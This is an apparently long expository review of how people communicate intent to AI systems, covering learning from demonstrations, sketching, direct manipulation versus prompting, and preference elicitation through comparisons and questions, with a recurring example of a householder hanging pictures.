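Several companies now sell agents that learn from recordings, and some of these products let users add the missing reasons in words. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's "Teach Claude a skill" feature, released in July, lets people record their screens and narrate while they work. Lau and colleagues, who designed SMARTedit, had suggested a similar approach, noting that people naturally talk through their actions as they demonstrate and that much of the teaching may be in what they say. Someone who mentions "searching", for instance, probably wants a rule that looks for certain text. The householder could likewise say "two rows, because of the ceiling" while hanging the pictures.

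Some systems learn from users without asking for a demonstration. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent, built by engineers at the Japanese company NEC, that watches people's ordinary work and learns how their organisation does things. The paper reports that the agent completes 80.4% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of work on websites. That shows that it can use a browser well, but not that it has learned one person's way of working. An agent that watches all the time also sees more accidents and bad habits than one that watches a task the user chose to show it.

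Products differ in how they use a recording. Salesforce's system runs on the user's own computer and replays a single demonstration the same way each time. Salesforce's *GPA* argues that a more flexible agent might complete a workflow correctly nine times and then make up an action on the tenth, which could corrupt a patient's record. Predictable replay suits a form that people fill in the same way every day, but it would be little use for hanging pictures on a wall shaped differently from the one in the demonstration.

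OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes the flexible approach. According to *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026), a model watches the user perform a task once, works out what they intended and writes instructions in a text file. When the agent repeats the task, a model interprets those instructions in light of whatever is on the screen. This should cope better with a button that has moved, and users can read the text file, which addresses two of Lau's complaints.

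Vaughan suggests that demonstrations may replace prompts as the main way to teach an agent a skill. But the text file is itself a kind of prompt, written by a model. Anything the model fails to notice or put into words is lost before the agent starts work. If the householder's gaps grow slightly wider towards the left, the file might say only "hang the frames with even gaps". The householder could approve that sentence, because they may never have noticed that the gaps weren't even.

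## What can a sketch or a mark on the page convey?

Someone arranging frames on a wall can draw the gaps growing wider towards the left without having to describe them in words. Every line on a page has a position, a length and a direction, so a drawing conveys place, proportion, shape and the relations between things, even when the person hasn't thought about them. It usually leaves open what the things are, what they are made of and what they are for. Twelve boxes on an outline of the wall show which frame hangs above which, but not whether the frames are oak or steel, whether the round one is a photograph or a clock, or whether the empty patch on the right is for a lamp.

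Some of the worst misreadings happen when an AI system can't identify the object in a sketch. In *CommSketch*, Shi, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked people to sketch new kinds of toaster for an AI system, which mistook a triangular toaster for a tent and a bus-shaped toaster for a bus. AI systems can also get a mechanism wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Human-MLLM Interaction in Early-Stage Sketch-Based Design Ideation*, Shi and Choo (2026) describe a participant who wanted a conveyor belt to carry bread through an enclosed heater. The AI's pictures kept getting this mechanism wrong, so the participant stopped using the AI and drew the toaster from the front and the side.

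### Which strokes belong in the picture?

Some marks show what the result should look like, while others are instructions for producing it. In a sketch of a wall of pictures, an arrow from the grandmother's portrait to the top row means that the portrait should move there. A cross through a frame probably means that the picture should be removed, but designers also use a crossed box as a placeholder for any picture.

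Developers can teach a model to tell instructions drawn on a picture apart from the picture's contents. *VibeEdit* (2026) uses pairs of before-and-after pictures and adds circles, arrows and short notes only to the "before" picture. To show a move, for example, it circles the object and its destination and joins them with an arrow. Because the "after" picture never contains these marks, the model should learn to act on them and leave them out of the result. This training doesn't teach the model how closely to follow a wobbly line, which depends on how carefully the person drew it.

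### Marks and words for changing a picture

Park, George and colleagues (2026) compared marks with words in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*. They asked 17 professional designers and 13 design students to change AI-generated pictures by typing, by drawing and handwriting with a pen, and with both available. Each participant tried all three methods, in varying order, and made seven edits with each to match a target picture on the screen.

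| Edit | Time with marks compared with text | What people used when they had both |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an object | No clear difference | Both, for 27 of 30 people |
| Changing an object's shape | No clear difference | More text than for other edits |
| Adding a pattern | No clear difference | Marks alone for 18 people, both for 12 |
| Copying a feature from another object | Faster | Mostly marks |
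| Turning an object | Faster (16.9 seconds against 30.3) | Mostly marks |
| Resizing an object | Faster | Mostly marks |
| Moving an object | Faster | Mostly marks |

Marks saved time when the edit involved position, size, direction or a link between two objects. Words worked well for familiar things: one participant would rather type "golden retriever" than draw one, because the AI can depict the breed from its name. *ScribbleEdit* (2026), a benchmark for editing pictures with marks alone, also focuses on moving, removing, resizing and flipping objects.

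Participants rated marks above text for expressing each kind of change they were asked about, including small local edits, appearance and spatial relations. The difference between marks and text narrowly missed statistical significance when participants rated whether they could express everything they wanted overall (p = 0.056 after correction). They rated having both above text alone on every question. They also rated having both above marks alone overall and for local edits and appearance, but there was no clear difference for spatial relations, size or copying features.

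Marks also felt like less work than text. Average mental demand was 3.7 with text, 2.6 with marks and 2.8 with both, and frustration was 3.8 with text, 2.8 with marks and 2.2 with both. Some people disliked switching between pen and keyboard, and others worried that the system would misread their handwriting.

People in the text condition also used a mouse to brush over the region they wanted to change. They could already point at the right window or lamp, so pointing alone can't explain the advantage of marks. But using a mouse as well as a keyboard may have slowed them down, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the pen.

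The study measured how well people felt they could express a change. The questionnaire told them to ignore the resulting pictures, and nobody scored how well those pictures matched the targets. The pictures could have missed details in the marks because the prototype turned the marks back into words. A language model wrote a description of the edit, choosing from seven types, and passed it to the image model. An arrow that ends exactly above the sofa could become "move the lamp to the right", which leaves out the exact position. Image models can learn to follow marks more directly, and *Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* (2026) reports large improvements from training one to do so.

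### Drawn goals for robots

In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to rearrange objects on a counter to match a drawing of the finished scene. They already had about 80,000 recordings of people operating the robot remotely, but no matching drawings. So they sketched the final scenes of 500 recordings by hand and used the sketches to help train a program that turns photographs into line drawings. The program then drew the final scene of each recording.

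They compared this robot with one that took written instructions and one that took a photograph of the goal. All three did about equally well on most simple tasks. When the researchers added five to nine stray objects to the counter, the robot with the drawing missed the target position by 4.8 pixels on average, and the robot with the photograph by 8.0. A photograph includes everything in view, while people draw only what they think matters, so a drawing also shows what they consider unimportant.

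The drawing also led to smaller errors than ambiguous written instructions, averaging 4.5 pixels compared with 8.0. One such instruction was to move an apple near "the orange" when there were several oranges. Other instructions used phrases that the robot given written instructions had never learned, such as "complete the rainbow", and a current robot would probably understand more of them.

The robot with the drawing failed to stand cans and bottles upright. It tended to put them in the right place without turning them. The robot with the photograph made the same mistake, so the drawing may not have been the cause. Tracing helped a lot. In one task, the average error was 3.5 pixels when the person traced over a photograph of the scene and 7.2 pixels when they drew freehand beside it. The householder would therefore do better to draw on a photograph of the wall than on a blank sheet.

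In more recent work, the robot draws too. *Action-Sketcher* (2026) describes a system that marks its plan on a picture of the scene, so that people can approve or change it before the robot moves. A mark on the table shows how far left the book will go, which the instruction "Place the book left of the mug" leaves open. A similar preview of the wall would let the householder see, before anyone drilled a hole, that the picture of their grandmother was going in the bottom corner.

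### Starting from a blank page

When someone draws an arrow on a photograph of a lamp, the photograph already shows that the object is a lamp. On a blank page, the drawing itself has to show that. This may be why sketching did so much worse in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026). Nine design students invented mascots for three apps, spending 20 minutes on each. To get AI pictures for inspiration, they typed, sketched, or sketched and added short typed tags. They then drew their own ideas on paper.

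The students found it harder to express themselves by sketching alone than by typing. The probability that sketching alone was worse was 95% for setting the direction of the search and 98% for setting its scope. It was also 99% likely that it was less enjoyable and gave less support for exploring ideas. Adding tags removed most of the disadvantage, though exploration still scored somewhat lower than with text. Overall, the students preferred typing.

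The students produced 68 ideas after sketching, 55 after typing and 54 after using sketches with tags. With so few students, the extra ideas from sketching could easily be due to chance, and the study found no clear differences in variety or quality. Ideas produced after using sketches with tags were probably slightly less original than those produced after typing. On average, each was grouped with ideas from about 2.2 of the eight other students, compared with about 1.7 for ideas produced after typing.

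The prototype put sketching at a disadvantage. In both sketching conditions, a hidden prompt instructed the 2022 image model to add new details to the drawing. The researchers also kept the pictures rough to make students think, but didn't tell them so until afterwards. One student drew a snail and got back a two-legged creature whose shell had become a horn. Some students reasonably thought results like this were technical glitches. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model could interpret the same sketches.

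People can also supply the missing words by talking as they draw. In the toaster study by Shi and colleagues, 12 people only sketched, while another 12 could also speak and have their words transcribed. When participants opened a chat window, a language model gave its interpretation of the design. Both groups could then type corrections or ask for pictures.

The people who could talk gave a median rating of 6 out of 7 for alignment with the AI, compared with 3.5 for those who only sketched. This was the only one of 13 ratings that still differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Median ratings for expressiveness were 6 and 4.5, but that difference was no longer significant after the correction, and ratings of partnership and ownership hardly differed. Correcting the AI's basic understanding was the most common response for three of the people who only sketched, and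 for none of those who could talk.

Nine people in the talking group mentioned what the toaster should be like to use, such as portable or safe, compared with two in the other group. The comparison is uneven because the researchers counted speech for the talking group but only drawings and written labels for the other.

Much of the benefit of speaking while sketching may have come from naming the object. The standard prompt for interpreting the sketches didn't mention toasters, and one person who had only sketched corrected the AI by typing "Toaster". Comparing speech with a captioned sketch would show how much talking adds beyond the name. Speech could still convey reasons, as it can during a demonstration. But the system kept the whole transcript without linking it to particular strokes, so a remark could remain after the person had erased what it described.

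### Finding out by drawing

People also draw to find out what they want. In *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation*, Donald Schön (1992) argued that designers look at what is on the page, change it and look again, and that their intentions develop as they do so. He thought most design knowledge is tacit.

Schön's example is Petra, an architecture student designing a school. She drew six classrooms, decided they were too small in scale to do much with, and rearranged them into three L shapes. She then noticed that each L put neighbouring school years together and that the layout created a "home base" and other usable spaces. Schön and Wiggins argue in *Kinds of Seeing in Designing* (1992) that people can't foresee all the consequences of a change but are remarkably good at recognising them afterwards. Drawing one change at a time therefore lets designers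 handle more considerations than they could plan for. In a talk the same year, Schön called the consequences a designer notices after a change the situation's "back-talk".

People can also see different things in the same lines. Schön and a colleague showed several architects the outline of a library. One saw simple entrances at the ends and complex ones in the middle. Another saw three pods around a central space, and later saw that the outline could also be two Ls back to back, which gave him a new problem to work on. This ambiguity helps a designer who is still looking for ideas, but a system producing a picture must settle on one reading.

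This account rests on close study of a few designers, and Schön and Wiggins admit that they inferred Petra's thinking from a short description. Petra also said that grouping the years was what she had wanted "educationally anyway", so the drawing may have reminded her of something she already wanted rather than given her a new idea. A reminder would be just as useful to the householder. If they wrote a name in each box of their sketch, they would eventually have to write "Grandma", and might notice if that box was in the bottom corner.

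### Does a polished picture interrupt this?

AI tools can turn a rough sketch into a finished-looking picture before the person has had much time to look at the sketch. *Drag or Traction* (2026) argues that finished-looking output leaves little back-talk, and explores rougher output as a way to encourage people to work on it. It cites an earlier experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which AI increased designers' fixation on existing ideas. According to *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), designers who saw AI images also had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those in a baseline condition. The mascot study didn't compare rougher pictures with polished ones, so it can't show whether rougher pictures solve the problem.

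A finished picture can also give people something to respond to. One of Shi and Choo's participants drew a rough sketch of a toaster, and the AI turned the sketch into a simple grid of blocks. The participant then asked for a version that would appeal to children and a way to heat the blocks. Six people in the talking group of the later toaster study said the AI turned their rough sketches into usable designs.

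However, Petra had drawn every line she was looking at, whereas the system makes many of the choices in an AI picture. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* therefore warns researchers not to treat such pictures as straightforward evidence of what users prefer. Polished pictures could plausibly interrupt people who are still working out what they want, but the fixation experiment measured people's ideas, not whether they ended up with something they wanted. As an easy precaution, the householder can draw three or four layouts before asking for a realistic picture of any of them, or tell the system to show plain rectangles until they have chosen one.

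## When does changing the result by hand beat asking for the change?

Changing a result by hand usually beats asking when the change is small, hard to describe and easy to judge by eye, if there is a control for it. Asking works better when the same change applies to many things, when it takes many steps, or when there is no control for it.

A householder dragging a frame can watch the gap change and stop when it looks right, so they don't need to think of a number to set an exact distance. If they type "a bit wider" instead, the system chooses the distance, and they have to write another request each time it chooses badly.

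Moving one frame by hand also leaves the others in place, so the householder keeps everything they have already accepted. A system that redoes the layout after each request may change something else, and the householder then has to check the whole wall again.

Visible controls also remind people what they can change, as Shneiderman argued. A user who sees a slider for the gap may realise that they care about it.

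### Making maps by hand, by prompt or both

In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) watched 18 people make interactive maps with three tools. Twelve were professional data journalists, and the rest were students and researchers. Half had little experience with JavaScript, the programming language behind the maps, though many of these were expert mapmakers.

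The first tool was cartokit, a research editor in which users change a map with menus, sliders and colour fields while the software writes the program. The second was the same editor with a box for typed requests, which the language model GPT-5 carried out. The third was GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also running GPT-5, which participants used through a web chat. They copied its code into a separate program to see the map.

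In the combined editor, a click and a prompt produce the same kind of thing, a structured edit from a fixed list. The finished program is the starting program with every edit applied in order:

program = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(starting program)) …)

Here each δ is one edit. For example, a request to show the Democratic vote share by precinct in political colours might become four edits: making the layer a choropleth (a map that shades each area according to a value), picking the vote-share column, dividing the values into equal intervals, and applying a red-to-blue colour scheme. The software stops the model from writing anything but valid edits, so it can't, for example, edit a column that doesn't exist. The user can see the model's choices in the menus and undo them one at a time or change any by hand.

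With each tool, participants had up to 30 minutes to copy a map from *The Washington Post* and 10 minutes to make a map of their own from supplied data. They rated their workload from 0 to 20 on scales such as effort and frustration, where lower scores are better.

| | Editor only | Editor with prompts | Copilot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished copying the map | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
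| Median time to copy it | 5 min 17 s | 7 min 11 s | Over 30 min |
| Average workload, copying | 4.33 | 4.86 | 10.02 |
| Average workload, own map | 4.88 | 4.95 | 10.51 |

Adding prompts to the editor didn't make people faster. It may have slowed them down, though the difference could be due to chance.

When participants could edit a map by hand or by prompt, they made only 181 of 2,946 edits (6.14%) by prompt. One prompt could make several edits, so they chose to prompt even less often than this percentage suggests. They wrote 55 prompts and made 2,765 edits by hand. The count doesn't show how much of the finished map came from prompts, because it treats a slight change of opacity and a switch to another type of map as one edit each.

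People mostly used prompts to avoid tedious work. Setting the boundaries between colours by hand took six to nine entries, so one participant asked for boundaries every ten percentage points on either side of zero. Others styled one layer by hand and asked the model to copy the style to another. This is close to programming by demonstration, with the user adding a sentence to say where the example should apply. A few people prompted because they couldn't find a control, and some tried ambitious analyses that the editor didn't offer.

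Ten of the 18 participants stopped prompting after the model failed or took too long. When it partly succeeded, they usually fixed the rest by hand. One participant asked for the 2020 layer to match the 2024 layer, noticed that the model had missed three edits, and immediately made them. Another didn't notice that the model had coloured a map by total votes instead of the Democratic lead, because the map looked plausible.

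Using an editor's menus may also give people the words they need to ask for changes, though the evidence comes from very few participants. Ten participants who had used a version of cartokit before trying Copilot wrote prompts that followed the editor's categories, such as layer type and colour scale. Of the four inexperienced programmers who finished the copying task with Copilot, three had used a version of cartokit first, and the other was a professional cartographer.

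### How much did the tool matter?

The maps suited cartokit, whose designers ran the study and chose tasks that people could finish with every tool. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may hold only in fields with mature visual editors, such as image processing or computer-aided design. All 18 participants had used mapping or drawing software before, but only 11 had programmed with a language model.

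Copilot and cartokit differed in much more than whether people asked in words or edited by hand. Copilot could write any program, including one that showed no map, while cartokit's edits always produced a working map. More than half the participants at some point got code from Copilot that displayed nothing. One participant asked Copilot to colour power plants by category and got the colours, but lost the symbol sizes, which had been correct. A fairer test of asking in words would have given people cartokit's prompt box and hidden its controls.

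The sessions also began in August 2025, and agents have since become much better at this work. In July 2026, Ziegler and colleagues gave the copying tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It finished two of the three without help. On the third, it had set up its browser badly and couldn't see the map well enough to judge its own changes, so it needed two prompts from a researcher who knew what was wrong. The 50% completion rate is therefore out of date. Each task took between 6 minutes 36 seconds and 20 minutes 36 seconds, not counting the time to write the instructions. Users can do something else while the agent works, so its time matters less to them than their own.

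But Claude Code could compare its work with a picture of the map it was supposed to make. An agent arranging a wall has no such picture when the arrangement is only in the householder's head.

### What happens when agents inspect their own work?

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking improves visual work. Seven coding models completed 18 tasks, making things such as playable games and interactive charts, and raters compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. Telling an agent at the start to check its own work didn't help, and raters slightly preferred the unchecked versions, by a net 3.2 percentage points. Having a separate model review the work and return its findings helped by a net 13.2 to 23.8 points, depending on the design.

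The raters judged the work against a written brief, so the results show that a reviewer can help an agent do what somebody asked. A reviewer could plausibly have caught the map coloured by total votes, because the right column was in the request, but it would have had no reason to object to a shade of blue that the mapmaker disliked.

*Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation* (2026) reports that image models often diagnose flaws correctly but fail to correct them. In *VisRefiner* (2026), models revising their own code to reproduce a screenshot often made no noticeable improvement, though larger models did better. Those were older models, and current ones can probably do better.

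People still make small changes by hand even when they have newer agents. In *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding*, Zeng, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 78 computing students spend a week building interactive charts mostly by prompt, commonly with tools such as Codex and Claude Code. Of these students, 59.0% said they still had to change 10% to 30% of the code themselves. Getting margins and positions right by prompt took many attempts. 42.3% said they made a change by hand if that would be quick, and 38.5% if it affected only a few settings of one component. The students reported this themselves, and they were editing code rather than dragging things. Still, the results suggest that the last few adjustments are often quicker to make by hand than to describe in a prompt.

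### Pointing at what should change

Some of the benefit of direct control comes from pointing. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface in which users select part of a text, program or drawing and type what should happen to it. If a user selects two words and types "synonym", the model replaces only those words. The interface, rather than the model, keeps the rest unchanged. Users can also drag an object into a request instead of describing it, and each request becomes a button they can reuse elsewhere.

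Twelve people made specified changes with DirectGPT and with a copy of ChatGPT, both running GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average task took 56 seconds with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with ChatGPT. People needed 1.9 prompts with DirectGPT instead of 3.7, and their prompts averaged about 6 words instead of 20. They rated their DirectGPT results 4.84 out of 5 for closeness to the target, compared with 3.89 for ChatGPT.

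Closeness improved by 1.58 points when participants edited text and 1.17 when they edited drawings, but by only 0.10 for code, which could easily be chance. Participants explained that code is easy to refer to, because a phrase like "the first inner for loop" picks out one place. One said it was "horrible" to describe a place in a long text by its paragraphs, sentences and repeated words. So pointing helps most when the parts have no easy names. The householder can easily say "Grandma's portrait", but would find it harder to describe the gap just left of the second frame in the middle row.

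A current model would probably narrow the difference in speed, because GPT-3.5 sometimes removed a smiley face's eyes when people asked it to remove the nose. But the interface protects everything outside the selection, however skilled the model is. One participant said it was "basically impossible" to check that ChatGPT had changed nothing else in a text.

DirectGPT is only partly direct, because the user points to what should change but still has to describe the change. That works for "synonym" or "red", but "a little warmer" leaves the model to decide how much warmer.

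### Turning a phrase into a slider

In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to solve that problem with a technique called Malleable Prompting. If someone asks for a funny blog post comparing two phones, the software can turn "funny" into a slider, "price" into a menu of things to compare, and a request for a table into an on-off switch.

To set the strength of "funny", the system works out how likely each possible next word is with and without that word in the request. It then scales the difference by the slider's value, λ:

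log p(at λ) = log p(without) + λ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

At 0, "funny" has no effect, and at 1 it has its ordinary effect. The slider goes up to 3 in steps of 0.5. Suppose the chance that the next word is "glitter" is 1% without "funny" and 2% with it. Setting the slider to 3 doubles the 1% three times, to 8%. The system then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. It adds the effects of multiple sliders together.

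A language model rated how strongly each quality came through on a scale from 1 to 7. Raising the intended strength by one point raised the rating by an average of 0.61 points with the new method, and by 0.32 when the prompt gave a number, such as "formality: 2/7". A perfectly calibrated slider would raise it by one point, so these sliders still have less effect than their positions suggest. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

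In the user study, 12 people tried to match emails and explanations that differed in qualities such as tone, format and audience. Their texts had an average of 3.61 of the four target qualities with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with ordinary prompts. The improvement was small, and both methods used Qwen3-8B, a small model that may follow typed instructions less well than current leading models.

Participants' comments explain the appeal of the controls better than the scores do. Eleven of the 12 described trouble saying how much of a quality they wanted. One wanted a text cut to half its length but got one cut to a fifth, and could only use words like "slightly" to ask for some of it back. Users can specify length by asking for 200 words, but warmth and formality have no such unit. Of the 769 adjustments participants made to their controls, 659 were to sliders.

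A slider marked "funny" still controls only the amount of the model's version of "funny", however, so someone who likes dry understatement may get more and more exaggeration as they turn it up. Some participants had to try a slider's maximum before they understood the positions in between. Eight of the 12 said they would often rather just type for simple, well-defined tasks.

In the comparisons so far, people were shown a target, which makes the results easy to score but may understate the value of direct control. A person who can see the target can describe it, for example as "a bulleted plan for a manager". People who are still working out what they want can't do that, and they may have more need to adjust something and see the effect. The mapmakers did this when they made maps of their own, but nobody scored those maps.

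### When words were faster

*A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation* (Valadez, Avina and Signer, 2026) came closer to the comparison missing from the map study. Users could perform the same operations with controls or a prompt box on a 3D model of about 15,000 buildings in Tokyo. Twelve people, none of them frequent users of 3D software, did four tasks with the controls, four with prompts and four with both. One task was to make all the school buildings blue.

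Prompts alone were fastest, averaging 134.5 seconds per task, compared with 164.5 seconds for prompts and controls together and 202.2 seconds for controls alone. This is the opposite of the result for the maps, probably for two reasons. First, most of the 3D tasks involved changing whole groups of buildings, which is easy to do with words. Second, the controls were mainly menus and text boxes, and users had to press a button before the scene changed, so they lost the immediate feedback that provides much of the benefit of direct control.

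Yet ten of the 12 people ranked prompts last, and eight ranked the combination first. Ten said the controls alone gave them the most control. One reason may be that 33 of the 48 results from prompts alone needed correcting. The language model, Mistral Small 3.2, often left out a step, and a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Participants noticed 27 of the 33 errors. Those who had used the controls before using prompts alone seemed to notice more of them (93% compared with 54%), but with so few people this could be chance.

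In a final task with no time limit, ten people used both prompts and controls, two used only the controls and nobody used only prompts. The ten typically started with a typed request and then adjusted the result with the controls. Some also used prompts to see what the system would suggest. Anthropic describes a similar process for Claude Design, which builds a first version from a description and lets the user refine it through conversation, comments, direct edits or sliders that Claude makes.

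Valadez and colleagues also report that people improved much more with the controls than with prompts. People who used the controls in their first session averaged 287 seconds per task, and those who used them in their third averaged 169. For prompts, the averages were 129 and 120 seconds. But each person used each method in only one session, so these figures compare different groups of about four people, and the later group had already practised with the other methods. Even after that practice, people were slower with the controls than with prompts.

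### Where direct control fails

Repetition is the clearest weakness of making changes by hand, as Hutchins and colleagues recognised in 1985. Masson and colleagues give the example of "all red circles", which may be easier to type than to select by hand. Each click is another chance to miss a circle, and the user's visual judgement adds nothing after the first one.

Long sequences cause trouble even without repetition, because the user has to know which steps to take and in what order. In the 3D study, three tasks that needed operations in a precise order accounted for 30% of all errors. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, a participant wanted to colour power plants by energy source but couldn't find that column in the menu. The map was set to show quantities, so cartokit had hidden every column that didn't contain numbers, and nothing on the map showed that the setting had to be changed first.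 The participant asked the model, which changed the setting and then applied the colours.

A control may also be missing. One of the mapmakers said they hadn't asked the model for certain kinds of spatial analysis because they hadn't seen tools for it in the editor. Seeing the controls helped people remember what they could do, but it also limited what they thought to ask for.

People seem to get stuck less often because a tool can't do something than because they can't find or understand its controls. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chat and Clicks*, watched nine newcomers use two complex visual tools and recorded 159 moments when they got stuck. Only 15 involved something the tool couldn't fully do. In 40 cases people didn't know what something meant, in 31 they couldn't find it, and in 25 they didn't know how to use it. The rest were about unexpected behaviour or what to do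 next. So the researchers built a browser extension that adds explanations, highlights and extra controls to the page. In a test, 12 people completed tasks 25% faster with it than with a chat-based assistant, with 100% accuracy instead of 91.7%.

Another answer is to let users make the controls they need. *Seizing the Means of Direct Manipulation* (Cao, Lubin and Chasins, 2026) describes a system that lets programmers add their own visual controls to whatever they are working on. In one example, a programmer draws a circle for each position in memory, notices that one is in the wrong place, and clicks on an alternative position to correct the program. The paper shows that the system can reproduce small parts of several earlier tools, but not that people would find it worth building a control for a single job. Users would also have to know what they wanted to adjust before they could build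 a control for it.

Judging by eye can fail too. One of the students in Zeng and colleagues' study made a map of crime in New York, and the agent reset the map's colour scale whenever the user chose a different range of years. The highest value was about 302,000 for 2006 to 2024 and about 34,000 for 2013 to 2014, but both maps looked much the same. Someone adjusting the dates by hand would see the effect of each change immediately and could still draw the wrong conclusion.

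Finally, some people can judge a result without having the skill to make it. A user who can see that a portrait doesn't look like their grandmother may make it worse by trying to fix it by hand. Unlike a blank canvas, Cartokit largely avoided this problem because every edit produced a working map, so users needed judgement more than programming skill.

Even someone with steady hands can get stuck making one small change at a time. Suppose the householder has a neat grid but would prefer a single long row. Moving the first frame or two out of the grid makes the wall look worse, so they may put the frames back and never find the row. To find it by eye, they would need to see it finished first. One of Zeng and colleagues' students was similarly stuck, trying to show how votes changed between two elections with arrows joining pairs of points. The agent suggested a dumbbell chart, in which a line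 joins each state's two values. The student hadn't thought of the design but could see that it worked.

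## Can a system find out what the user wants by asking?

A system can learn a lot by asking if the user has an answer and the question is about something that matters. If it sketches the pictures in a neat grid and in a single long row, and asks the householder which they like better, they can answer quickly without knowing any terms for arranging pictures. However, people's answers also depend on how the system asks.

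### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Suppose someone can play one of two bets. The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two pay almost the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose one bet from each of several pairs like this. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. Yet 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

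Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they reversed them, so they weren't just indifferent. Carelessness can't explain the reversals either, because 144 of the students never reversed in the opposite direction. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money, gave each answer three times and heard their earlier answers. When they had chosen the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino customers in Las Vegas.

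Lichtenstein and Slovic think people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to other features. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the size of the losses affected only their choices.

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded more broadly that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had. The householder might choose an even grid over a layout with one huge portrait in the middle, but rate the portrait layout higher out of ten. An agent would notice this conflict only if it asked for both a choice and a rating, and it would then have to decide which answer to rely on.

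Constructed preferences may not last either. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If an agent saves an answer given during a decision as a permanent fact about the user, it could later act on a preference the user no longer has.

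People also answer questions when they have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticises the usual way of training AI models on people's ratings because the standard models of choice don't separate these answers from constructed preferences or from the effects of wording and order. A householder who doesn't care about the width of the gaps will still pick one of two pictures if the system insists. Offering "I don't mind" as an option would avoid some of these answers.

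### When grading changes the standard

Some people change their answers because they have learned something. Shankar and colleagues, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), watched nine practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks of a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Participants gave each output a thumbs up or down, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

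Five of the nine changed their standards as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

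People therefore need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria are. Both participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found that helpful, and one who chose criteria before grading any outputs said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

It is hard to tell whether drift brings people closer to what they want. Noticing a new kind of mistake teaches a user something, but a user who relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it may just be giving up. One participant also gave outputs bad grades only to be consistent with earlier grades. A system should therefore let users go back and change their answers, as several participants wanted to do.

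### Learning from comparisons

Many systems learn preferences by showing people two options at a time. They usually assume that people mostly pick the option they like better, and make more mistakes when the two are close. The Bradley–Terry formula expresses this assumption:

P(user picks A over B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) measure how much the user likes each option, and β measures how reliably they pick the one they like more. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β(r(A) − r(B)) is about 1.39, they pick A 80% of the time.

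Suppose a system thinks that a grid and a long row are equally likely to be the householder's favourite layout. It shows them two sample walls, one more like a grid than the other. Someone who favours the grid would pick the more grid-like wall 80% of the time, while someone who favours the row would pick it 20% of the time. If the householder picks the more grid-like wall, the system's belief in the grid rises from 0.50 to:

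(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

If a second pair of walls gets the same kind of answer, it rises to:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

Two quick answers can make a system quite confident, but only if each answer is separate evidence. If the system shows the same pair twice, the householder may repeat the first answer just to be consistent, and the second answer adds almost no evidence. Bias from the way the question is presented is worse. If the householder always picks the more grid-like wall because it looks neater in a small picture, more answers will make the system surer of the wrong layout.

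### Choosing the next question

Since users won't answer questions all day, systems try to ask the most informative ones first. A common measure is information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty about the answer if the system already knew what the user wanted

Computer scientists measure this in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before the first comparison above, the system can predict which wall the householder will pick no better than chance, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Given their favourite, it could still predict the answer only 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits. The expected gain from the first question is therefore 0.28 bits. The gain falls to 0.18 bits for the second question and would be only 0.07 for a third, so the system might reasonably stop after two.

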